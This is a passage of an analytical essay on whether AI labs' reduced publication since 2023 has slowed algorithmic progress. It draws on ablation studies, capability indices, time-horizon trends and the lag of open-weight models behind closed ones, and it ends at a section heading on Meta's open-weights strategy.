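The regression treats shared progress as a fixed multiplier, worth 7.5 times the compute at any model size, but the benefit of some methods varies with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tries to identify where the gain came from.

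Researchers took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. These tests, called ablations, covered components such as the optimiser and the way the model encodes word order. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than ten. Because the gains overlapped, the combined model improved on an older design by only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

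The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated a gap of 77 times at the scale of 2017's training runs. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run, even if nobody improves the design further.

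Another idea whose value grew with scale was a correction to how labs divided compute between bigger models and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and colleagues published a rule that favoured bigger models. DeepMind showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that labs should increase both equally. The old rule did little harm in small models but wasted compute in large ones. Open publication spread both the mistake and the correction, although Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows which rule many developers followed.

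In total, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The transformer contributed 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, together 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of about 2.6. They trained only models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so their figures for frontier models rest on a very long extrapolation. They also left out better training data because they considered the published estimates too uncertain.

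The models in the MIT data date from after the field had adopted the transformer, so the regression can't measure the transformer's contribution, and its growing advantage over older designs shows up as a return to compute. Compute could have driven most of the gains from 2022 to 2025 only because Google had published a design in 2017 that made such large training runs worthwhile. If a lab today found something comparable and kept it secret, its rivals would gain less from extra chips.

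Small research groups would also find it hard to recognise such an idea. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers in which mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university group testing it at the small scale would see a saving of about 9% and might well drop it. In that case, a large lab's report that the method works at 10²⁵ would be worth more to rivals than the original paper.

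Scale-dependent ideas could also have inflated Anthropic's account, if the company credited algorithms with gains from larger training runs. Davidson's argument suggests that the error would be small. If a lab used 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, it would calculate a gain of about 3.3-fold. Comparing both sets of methods at the 2025 scale might give 2.5-fold instead. The error would be smaller if the lab made the comparison every few months, because compute would grow little in between. If most Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, growth in compute probably can't explain most of the gains in 2026, though training runs could have grown several-fold and still stayed below that level.

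### What counts as algorithmic progress

The disagreement is partly about what "algorithmic progress" means. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who acknowledges having no experience training language models, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that people use the term for several things that behave differently. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method, excluding the transformer itself, have increased training efficiency by a factor of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.

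Byrnes puts other advances in separate groups. Methods such as YaRN, which let models handle long texts, are probably very important but hard to express as a saving in compute. Better data has clearly helped, including answers that companies buy from human experts and text that larger models write to train smaller ones. RLHF and reasoning let models do new things, so "efficiency gains" is the wrong description for them. The remaining group is engineering that keeps particular chips busy. This work never ends, but its gains are limited because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its speed.

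Byrnes suspects double counting in the engineering group. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth about fourfold a year. At that rate, seven years would bring a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. For example, suppose a lab's chips run at 60% of peak speed. The lab buys more chips, the larger cluster runs at only 40%, and engineers get it back to 60%. The lab might record the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but its compute figures already include the extra chips, so multiplying the two counts the same improvement twice.

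In an earlier version, Byrnes credited core methods after the transformer and the Chinchilla correction with a gain of only three- to fivefold. Commenters objected that this was too low, pointing to refinements that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including those in DeepSeek's mixture of experts. Byrnes raised the figure to tenfold and gave long-context methods their own group. Some commenters also suggested that Amodei meant fourfold a year only for the present, with slower progress earlier. Byrnes replied that Amodei's claim would still imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years.

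Kaplan's statement contradicts Byrnes less directly than it first appears to, because Kaplan's main example of an advance is large-scale reinforcement learning, which Byrnes would leave out of the efficiency count. Epoch AI's definition of software progress includes better data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes "algorithmic progress" as a bit of a misnomer for it. Anthropic's gains could therefore have come mostly from data and reinforcement learning, with only modest improvements in core methods.

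Secrecy slows rivals more for some of these groups than for others. A trick for keeping one company's cluster busy is of little use to rivals with different chips, so they lose little when the company hides it. A recipe for writing good training text or designing reinforcement-learning tasks could work almost anywhere, and even open developers say little about their data. If those recipes now drive the frontier, labs are withholding more of what rivals need than the small gains in core methods would suggest. In the five-lab example, the slowdown rises from 7% to about 27% if ideas account for four-fifths of progress instead of one-fifth.

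Public methods and data can still produce large gains below the frontier. Byrnes discusses nanochat, a free program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to GPT-2's level for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 itself in 2019. Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from core methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. The last three make up a hundredfold gain from public knowledge that anyone can copy. That gain took seven years, though, and it doesn't show how soon secret frontier methods become public.

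### What a published idea still costs to use

A lab that reads about a method still has to make it work with its own model and chips. FlashAttention tripled the speed of some training setups but sped up others much less. Byrnes guesses that engineers can make a hasty first implementation up to 20 times faster, and that a further threefold speedup may still be possible many months later. The 41-fold spread in compute efficiency among models from the same company also suggests that knowing a method isn't enough, since researchers at one company presumably have access to the same secrets.

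Working out which ideas help takes compute as well as staff. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, proposed:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The labour can be human or AI. Doubling the labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, doubling the compute alone speeds it up by 37%, and doubling both doubles the speed. This explains how Kaplan can credit algorithms with most of the recent gains and still call compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Anthropic uses compute for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, even when the final training run is fairly small. The MIT regression includes only the compute for the training run, so it leaves out the compute a lab used to discover its methods.

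A paper that reports large-scale results saves its readers some of that research compute, because they can skip the experiments it covers. Suppose rivals' papers let a lab skip half the experiments it would otherwise need, without saving any labour. By Greenblatt's formula, the lab would slow by about 27% if the papers stopped, and could recover by doubling its research compute. At the rate the world's stock of AI chips is growing, a frontier lab might do that within a year. A university group that could not afford the experiments would not learn the results.

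## Whether capability trends slowed after publication fell

If losing access to each other's methods slowed AI labs, capabilities should have risen more slowly after OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023. Capabilities nearly stalled for a year after the report, but then rose at least as fast as before it. Over the same period, the labs greatly increased their spending, staff and chips, which could have hidden a slowdown caused by secrecy.

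### Two ways to measure capability

A single test can't track AI progress for long, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on one scale with this formula:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. On a test with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) would score 27%, GPT-4.5 (2.09) would score 50% and GPT-5 (2.65) would score 75%.

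A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the real results. This study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Researchers can then compare two models that were never scored on the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a regularly updated version of this scale. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and includes only models with at least four benchmark scores. Reducing capability to one number loses some information. Claude models, for instance, tend to do better on coding tests and worse on image tests than the formula predicts.

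METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each one takes skilled people. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, however long the model itself takes.

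### The record before and after March 2023

The table uses Epoch AI's data to compare three periods. The task lengths come from METR's original set of tasks.

| Period | Record on the index | Points a year | Record task length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2023 | 109 to 126 (from December 2021) | 13 | 9 seconds to 5.4 minutes (from May 2020) | 6.5 months |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | 126 to 127 | 1 | 5.4 to 8.6 minutes | 19 months |
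| April 2024 to November 2025 | 127 to 154 | 17 | 8.6 minutes to 4.8 hours | 4 months |

These rates depend on a few models at the ends of each period, and the early scores are very uncertain. The score of 109, for Google's GLaM, could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 116.

Fitting lines to all the records gives steadier results. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that the pace rose around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 8-point figure averages the fast stretch before GPT-4 and the nearly flat one after it. The change in pace could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

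A later Epoch AI analysis separates reasoning models from earlier ones. Record scores rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, to June 2026. Non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

If the reasoning-model trend had continued, the record would have been about 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, puts the record at 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached that month. That is about five months ahead of the trend. Part of the gap may come from revisions to the scale, since Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points in September and its newsletter gave the same model 169 in November.

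METR's measure also shows faster progress. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR released new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

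That is longer than 89 days, but it doesn't show that progress slowed in 2026, because the November results include new and much longer tasks. When METR last changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate is fairly stable on a fixed set of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

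The speed-up may be confined to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures. Those three are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning. The fourth measure uses unusual machine-learning problems, allows a model only five attempts and gives it no outside tools. Progress on it was steady, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

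### The quiet year after GPT-4

The best evidence in these trends that secrecy slowed capabilities research comes from the year after the GPT-4 report. OpenAI had not published how it built GPT-4, and no rival model matched its score until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later. Secrecy should delay followers in this way.

However, OpenAI's own best score barely rose either. GPT-4 Turbo scored only about one point higher in April 2024 than GPT-4 had in March 2023. In the five-lab model, the first lab to stop publishing loses almost nothing, so secrecy doesn't explain why OpenAI stalled. OpenAI may have been waiting for more chips or working on cheaper models.

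It would help to know whether the largest training runs had stopped growing, but we can't tell from the available estimates. Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo from their benchmark scores, so if the scores are flat, the estimates will be flat too, however much compute the labs used.

Reasoning models then produced the largest jump in capabilities. OpenAI introduced them 18 months after it stopped describing how it built its models, so secrecy didn't prevent the leading lab from finding the most valuable new method of the period. OpenAI might have found it sooner with more outside help, but we can't tell that from capability trends.

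### Did algorithms improve more slowly?

Capability scores reflect both extra computation and better methods, and secrecy mainly affects the methods. A more direct test is whether algorithmic progress slowed.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell to about a third of its previous level each year between 2012 and 2023, halving about every eight months. In 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that it fell to a sixth each year, halving in less than five months. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that algorithms improved faster after the labs stopped publishing.

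But the two estimates measure different things. The 2024 study covered only pre-training and judged models by how well they predicted text. The 2025 study used benchmark scores, so it also counted gains from better data and post-training. Reasoning models would raise the 2025 estimate a lot but barely affect the 2024 one.

The sixfold figure is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues first estimated how much a model gains from extra computation alone, using three generations of Meta's Llama models because Meta had trained models of different sizes with the same recipe within each generation. They then attributed to algorithms whatever computation couldn't explain, so a smaller estimated gain from computation meant a larger one from algorithms. The first Llama generation implied a fivefold algorithmic gain a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error, the range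 runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on how much extra compute is assumed to raise the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while Ho and colleagues' average slope works out at about 9 points. If training compute grows fourfold a year and the index rises by 14 points a year, algorithms need to improve about twofold a year with the steeper slope and about eightfold with the shallower one.

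Recent estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole training process differ almost as much. Cunningham and colleagues list one of 3.5-fold a year and another, from early 2026, of tenfold a year. These figures make a complete collapse in progress unlikely, but we can't tell from them whether progress would have been 50% faster if the labs had kept publishing.

### How much slower could progress be without anyone noticing?

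A calculation shows how large a loss could go unnoticed. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If training compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve sixfold each year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year.

Suppose that secrecy removes a third of the algorithmic gain, as in the five-lab example. Capability scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so the loss should apply on a logarithmic scale. The sixfold gain becomes 6^(2/3), or 3.3-fold, and effective compute grows 13-fold a year instead of 24-fold. With *c* for the yearly growth in compute and *a* for the yearly gain from algorithms, the slowdown is

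⅓ × ln *a* / (ln *a* + ln *c*)

which comes to about 19% here. The table repeats the calculation with other rates.

| Growth in training compute | Algorithmic gain | Effective compute, no loss | Effective compute, a third lost | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6× | 24× | 13× | 19% |
| 4.5× | 3× | 14× | 9× | 14% |
| 3.3× | 10× | 33× | 15× | 22% |
| 2× | 10× | 20× | 9× | 26% |

The 4.5-fold and threefold rates are older estimates from data that mostly end in 2023 or 2024. The 3.3-fold and tenfold pair is probably closest to current conditions. It assumes that training compute grows as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, because public data on training runs since 2024 are scarce. The last row is a guess at the position of a lab like Anthropic, which, according to Kaplan, has relied mainly on better algorithms.

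At current rates, secrecy that cut algorithmic progress by a third would slow the growth of effective compute by about a fifth. If the index has been rising by 14 points a year with that loss, it would have risen by about 18 without it. After two years, the frontier would be about 8 points lower than without the secrecy, or nearly seven months behind at the present pace.

Nobody would be able to detect a slowdown from secrecy in the trend, because the 90% range for the next record is about 10 points wide and there is no second AI industry that kept publishing to compare with this one. The trend also doesn't support the figure of a third, which is an assumption and could be much too high if secrets leak.

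### More staff, more chips and AI assistance

The labs' staff and chips have grown so quickly that this growth could have hidden even a large loss from reduced publication. Labs spend most of their research compute on experiments, which is how they make up for results they can no longer read. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

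AI systems now do part of the research as well. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents, working unaided, completed an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

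These figures measure completed tasks, and finishing more tasks doesn't necessarily speed up research as a whole. Epoch AI has some indirect evidence that it does. It found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged code that would have taken very high effort on about 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

Google DeepMind reported a much smaller effect. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, told an interviewer that AI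 helping to build its successors had been a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the effect grew very quickly or Kavukcuoglu used a looser definition.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is higher. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's heavily redacted study found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress there. In the five-lab example, a doubling would more than offset the slowdown from secrecy, leaving each lab at 132% of its old pace.

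AI help may not be this large everywhere. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also did badly on the judgement tasks in METR's November update. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

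The evidence of large gains from AI assistance comes almost entirely from 2026, and an influential trial in 2025 found that AI tools made software developers slower. AI assistance therefore can't have offset much of a slowdown in 2024 or 2025, when capabilities were already rising quickly. If secrecy did slow research in those years, extra money, staff and chips, or new methods such as reasoning, must have offset it.

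### Progress for each unit of research

Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which ought to remove the effect of extra staff and chips. Their rough estimate is that both triple every year. That gives a ratio of 1, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.

The ratio is uncertain because it depends on estimates such as how fast algorithms improve. It rises to about 2.1 if they improve tenfold a year and falls to about 0.8 if they improve 2.5-fold. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a single ratio, partly from data that predate the withdrawal, so it can't show whether the return to research changed in 2023.

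A cruder measure does show a fall in progress per unit of research. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, while research effort has roughly tripled each year, so after two years a unit of research yields about a ninth as many points as at the start. In the five-lab example, secrecy reduces a lab's progress for a given amount of research by a factor of only 1.5, so most of the ninefold fall must have other causes.

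One likely cause is that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep improving at a steady rate, and those industries didn't all stop publishing in the same few years. Diminishing returns to adding researchers would also contribute.

Secrecy should reduce the return to research soon after the labs stop publishing, and should hurt most the labs that had relied on other people's papers. If ideas are getting harder to find, the return should instead fall gradually and for everyone. In practice the two causes are hard to separate, because when one lab repeats an experiment that a rival has already run and kept secret, the first lab's records show only that progress took more work.

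Detecting a 1.5-fold drop would require fairly exact figures for research effort before and after 2023. Public headcounts mix researchers with sales and support staff, and labs rarely say how they divide their compute. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish staff numbers by role, spending on experiments over time and the training compute of new models. Even with those figures, the most convincing test would probably resemble the study of scientists during the First World War, which compared those who had relied heavily on foreign work with those who hadn't. A similar study of AI would need to compare labs or topics by how much they had relied on papers from OpenAI and Google before those papers stopped explaining how the best models worked.

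## How open and closed developers compare

If secrecy slows closed labs, they should lose ground to comparable open ones. Nobody can test this cleanly, because hardly any open developer has resources like those of OpenAI or Anthropic. The nearest substitute is the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which most 2026 estimates put at two to seven months.

The gap is between models, though, and one developer can release both kinds. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 141 and GPT-5 at 150 on its capabilities index. That difference reflects OpenAI's choice of which model to release openly, not its research ability. The gap is more informative about developers that release their best work and describe how they built it, as DeepSeek and Moonshot often do.

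### How far behind open-weight models are

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap averaged 7 points on Epoch's capabilities index, with an interval of 0 to 14. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

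Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind the record-holders, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The test for catching up was lenient. For each day, the researchers compared the best open-weight model with the most recent record-holder that wasn't clearly better. They resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

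The six-month figure fits the index better, since record scores have been taking nearly seven months to rise by 8 points. It's hard to say whether the lag grew after 2025, because Epoch AI calculated its second estimate differently.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka counted the days from the release of each open model's weights back to the first closed model on public sale with an equal or higher score. The closed models in the first three rows below were identified by matching Raschka's day counts to release dates.

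| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind | Closed model that got there first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 | Claude Fable 5 |

Part of K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag came from Moonshot's delay in releasing the weights. Moonshot began selling access on 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and released the weights twelve days later. The model was 52 days behind when customers could first use it. But the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

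Epoch AI warns that its estimate probably understates the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. Raschka notes that if a closed lab keeps a model to itself for three months before selling it, a measured lag of four months is really seven, unless the open lab also waited.

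Narrower tests show longer lags. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model at hacking tasks in October 2026 was six to seven months behind, and open models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A model can also score well on benchmarks even though few people find it useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 (from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI) can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic makes its money from.

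Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build open models, estimated the gap between open and closed models at 6 to 18 months in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*. After Kimi K3 came out, he revised his estimate in Interconnects to perhaps 3 to 5 months.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

A lag of a few months is surprisingly short given that the open labs have far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, while a speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

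If algorithms improve sixfold a year, those months would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.3. That leaves a nearly fivefold saving unexplained, though some of it could be error in the GPT-5 estimate.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers three ways a lab could make up a tenfold shortage. It could invent better methods than its richer rivals, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs.

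Ho doubts that labs short of compute invent faster. Scarcity pushes them towards risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced some good ones. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and some ideas, like the transformer, are worth more to labs with the biggest training runs. Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google developed most of the big advances, including reasoning models.

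Researchers in China also describe a shortage of chips. David Cheng, an investor at the venture-capital firm DCM, visited Chinese labs in 2026. According to a summary of his notes on the Chinese news site Huxiu, a senior researcher at a leading lab told him that the lab had got so much out of post-training because it couldn't get high-performance chips. Labs short of chips can't do exploratory training runs that might fail, so they miss the ones that would have worked.

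The evidence on copying is stronger. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, came out in late 2020, but DeepMind published the full method only in July 2021. In the meantime a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, from a few high-level facts about AlphaFold 2's design. After seven months RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and Ho estimates that it used about half the training compute. The team finished before it could read the paper, so this is about as clean a test of withheld methods as AI offers. Withholding the full method kept the team from matching AlphaFold 2, but the team still came within ten points.

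Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and several labs had their own versions within months. DeepSeek took 130 days to release R1, which Epoch AI estimates used roughly a tenth of o1's training compute, though its o1 figure is a very rough guess. Ho also reports hearing that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach within about two weeks of the announcement. If this hearsay is right, secrecy delayed Anthropic by about two weeks and DeepSeek by about four months. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer.

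Some of what spreads is the news that something works, which Ho calls a "four minute mile" effect. Staff who change employers also carry ideas with them.

Still, Ho doesn't think copying can close a tenfold gap. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the rival kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they learn from others hasn't let them skip experiments. Large labs can also copy from open labs, and they can study the open labs' models and reports in more detail than the open labs can study theirs.

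Ho thinks the poorer lab gains its clearest advantage by training on a stronger model's outputs. The lab sends a closed model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek passed R1's abilities to smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used.

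Training on another model's outputs transfers its abilities unevenly. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 28.9% on a harder mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. Ho's best guess is that using another model's outputs narrows a tenfold compute gap by several times without closing it. A saving of that size would explain most of the remaining fivefold difference in the Kimi K2.5 example.

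Lambert thinks copied outputs contributed relatively little, at most, to Kimi K3. Hiding the training method doesn't stop this kind of copying. To stop it, a lab would have to restrict who can use the model, and it would lose customers.

### Whether sharing speeds up a whole group of labs

Ho asks how one lab can keep up alone. Another view is that the open labs keep up together, because each builds on what the others publish. AI researchers Animesh Garg and Guohao Li argued along these lines in July 2026, contrasting closed US labs with Chinese labs that share training knowledge. This is their opinion, and no one has measured how much the sharing speeds up progress.

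Lambert ranked labs by their best models just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a favorable time to make the argument. The ranking put Moonshot third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Zhipu AI fifth, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, whose parent companies have far more money.

Techniques do pass between these labs. Lambert points out that Gated DeltaNet, the published idea behind Kimi K3's attention method, dates only from late 2024, and that Alibaba's Qwen models already use a related design.

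Knowledge also spreads when researchers move. The newsletter Interconnected (2026), reporting on a visit to Chinese labs, describes interns who do much of the core research. Most are PhD students who stay for a year or two, with the same access to data and computing power as full-time employees. They presumably take much of what they learn back to their universities or on to other labs, so some sharing would continue even if the labs published nothing.

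Factors other than sharing could well explain the Chinese labs' success. Lambert thinks it is cheaper to catch up than to invent the next paradigm, and that US labs put more of their effort into big steps forward. Chinese labs have also had fewer users to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training. That may be changing, since Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3 came out. Amazon, which isn't short of chips, released its best open-weight model about three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's.

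A better test would compare open and closed labs within China, since they face the same chip shortage. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.6 Max. Alibaba's practice at the time was to sell its largest models only as a service. Epoch AI scores the two models at 151.6 and 150.2, a difference well within the margin of error. One pair of models is limited evidence, and Alibaba could read everything that Moonshot and DeepSeek published.

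Labs also choose how open to be partly according to how well they are doing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that a company without enough hardware to serve every user can still gain influence by releasing its weights. According to Stanford HAI, Baidu had a closed strategy before it released some of its flagship models. Ho notes that Baidu credited DeepSeek's example for the change. ByteDance, whose Doubao has 300 million users, keeps its flagship model closed.

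In July 2026 Alibaba promised to release the weights of a very large model, Qwen 3.8, but in November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, claiming performance that rivalled Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot and Zhipu AI have started to attach revenue thresholds to their open licences, according to the Huxiu summary.

If labs tend to close their models once they catch up, the best open model will usually trail the best closed one, regardless of how secrecy affects research. Moonshot is the main exception so far. It released K3.1 Pro's weights even though one Artificial Analysis index ranked the model above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

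### How much of the gap compute explains

If open and closed labs were equally good at turning compute into capability, a closed lab with ten times the compute would still lead by 9 to 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The measured gap in early 2026 was 8 points. Compute alone could therefore explain the whole gap, which suggests that closed labs' methods are not much better.

Some of the open labs' efficiency comes from training on closed models' outputs, however. If this cuts the compute they need by a factor of three, it gains them 4 to 7 points. Without it, the gap would be 12 to 15 points, and compute would account for 9 to 15 of those. The closed labs' methods would then be ahead by 0 to 3 points, or less than three months of progress. If the current gap is really 12 points rather than 8, because of unreleased models and benchmarks that flatter open models, the closed labs'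 advantage in methods grows to 4 to 7 points, or roughly four to six months. All of these inputs are rough, but four to six months is a fair guess at the largest lead the closed labs have gained from secrecy.

It is much harder to tell from the lag between open and closed labs how much secrecy has slowed the closed ones. A very large slowdown looks unlikely, because the open labs would then have been catching up, and the lag hasn't clearly shrunk since 2023. A moderate slowdown could easily have occurred, since secrecy slows both sides and the lag reflects only the difference.

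In the five-lab example, three labs are secretive and two publish. The secretive labs run at 85% of the speed they would have under full sharing, and the publishing labs run at 76%. If the frontier advances by 14 points a year, the gap between the two groups widens by about 1.5 points a year, too little to detect in estimates with margins of error as wide as Epoch AI's.

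## Meta's open-weights strategy

Meta released the weights of its best models from 2023 to 2025, kept its next models closed from April 2026, and resumed releasing some weights that August. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in advance how he expected openness to help the company, so we can compare his reasons with what happened.

### Zuckerberg's case in 2024

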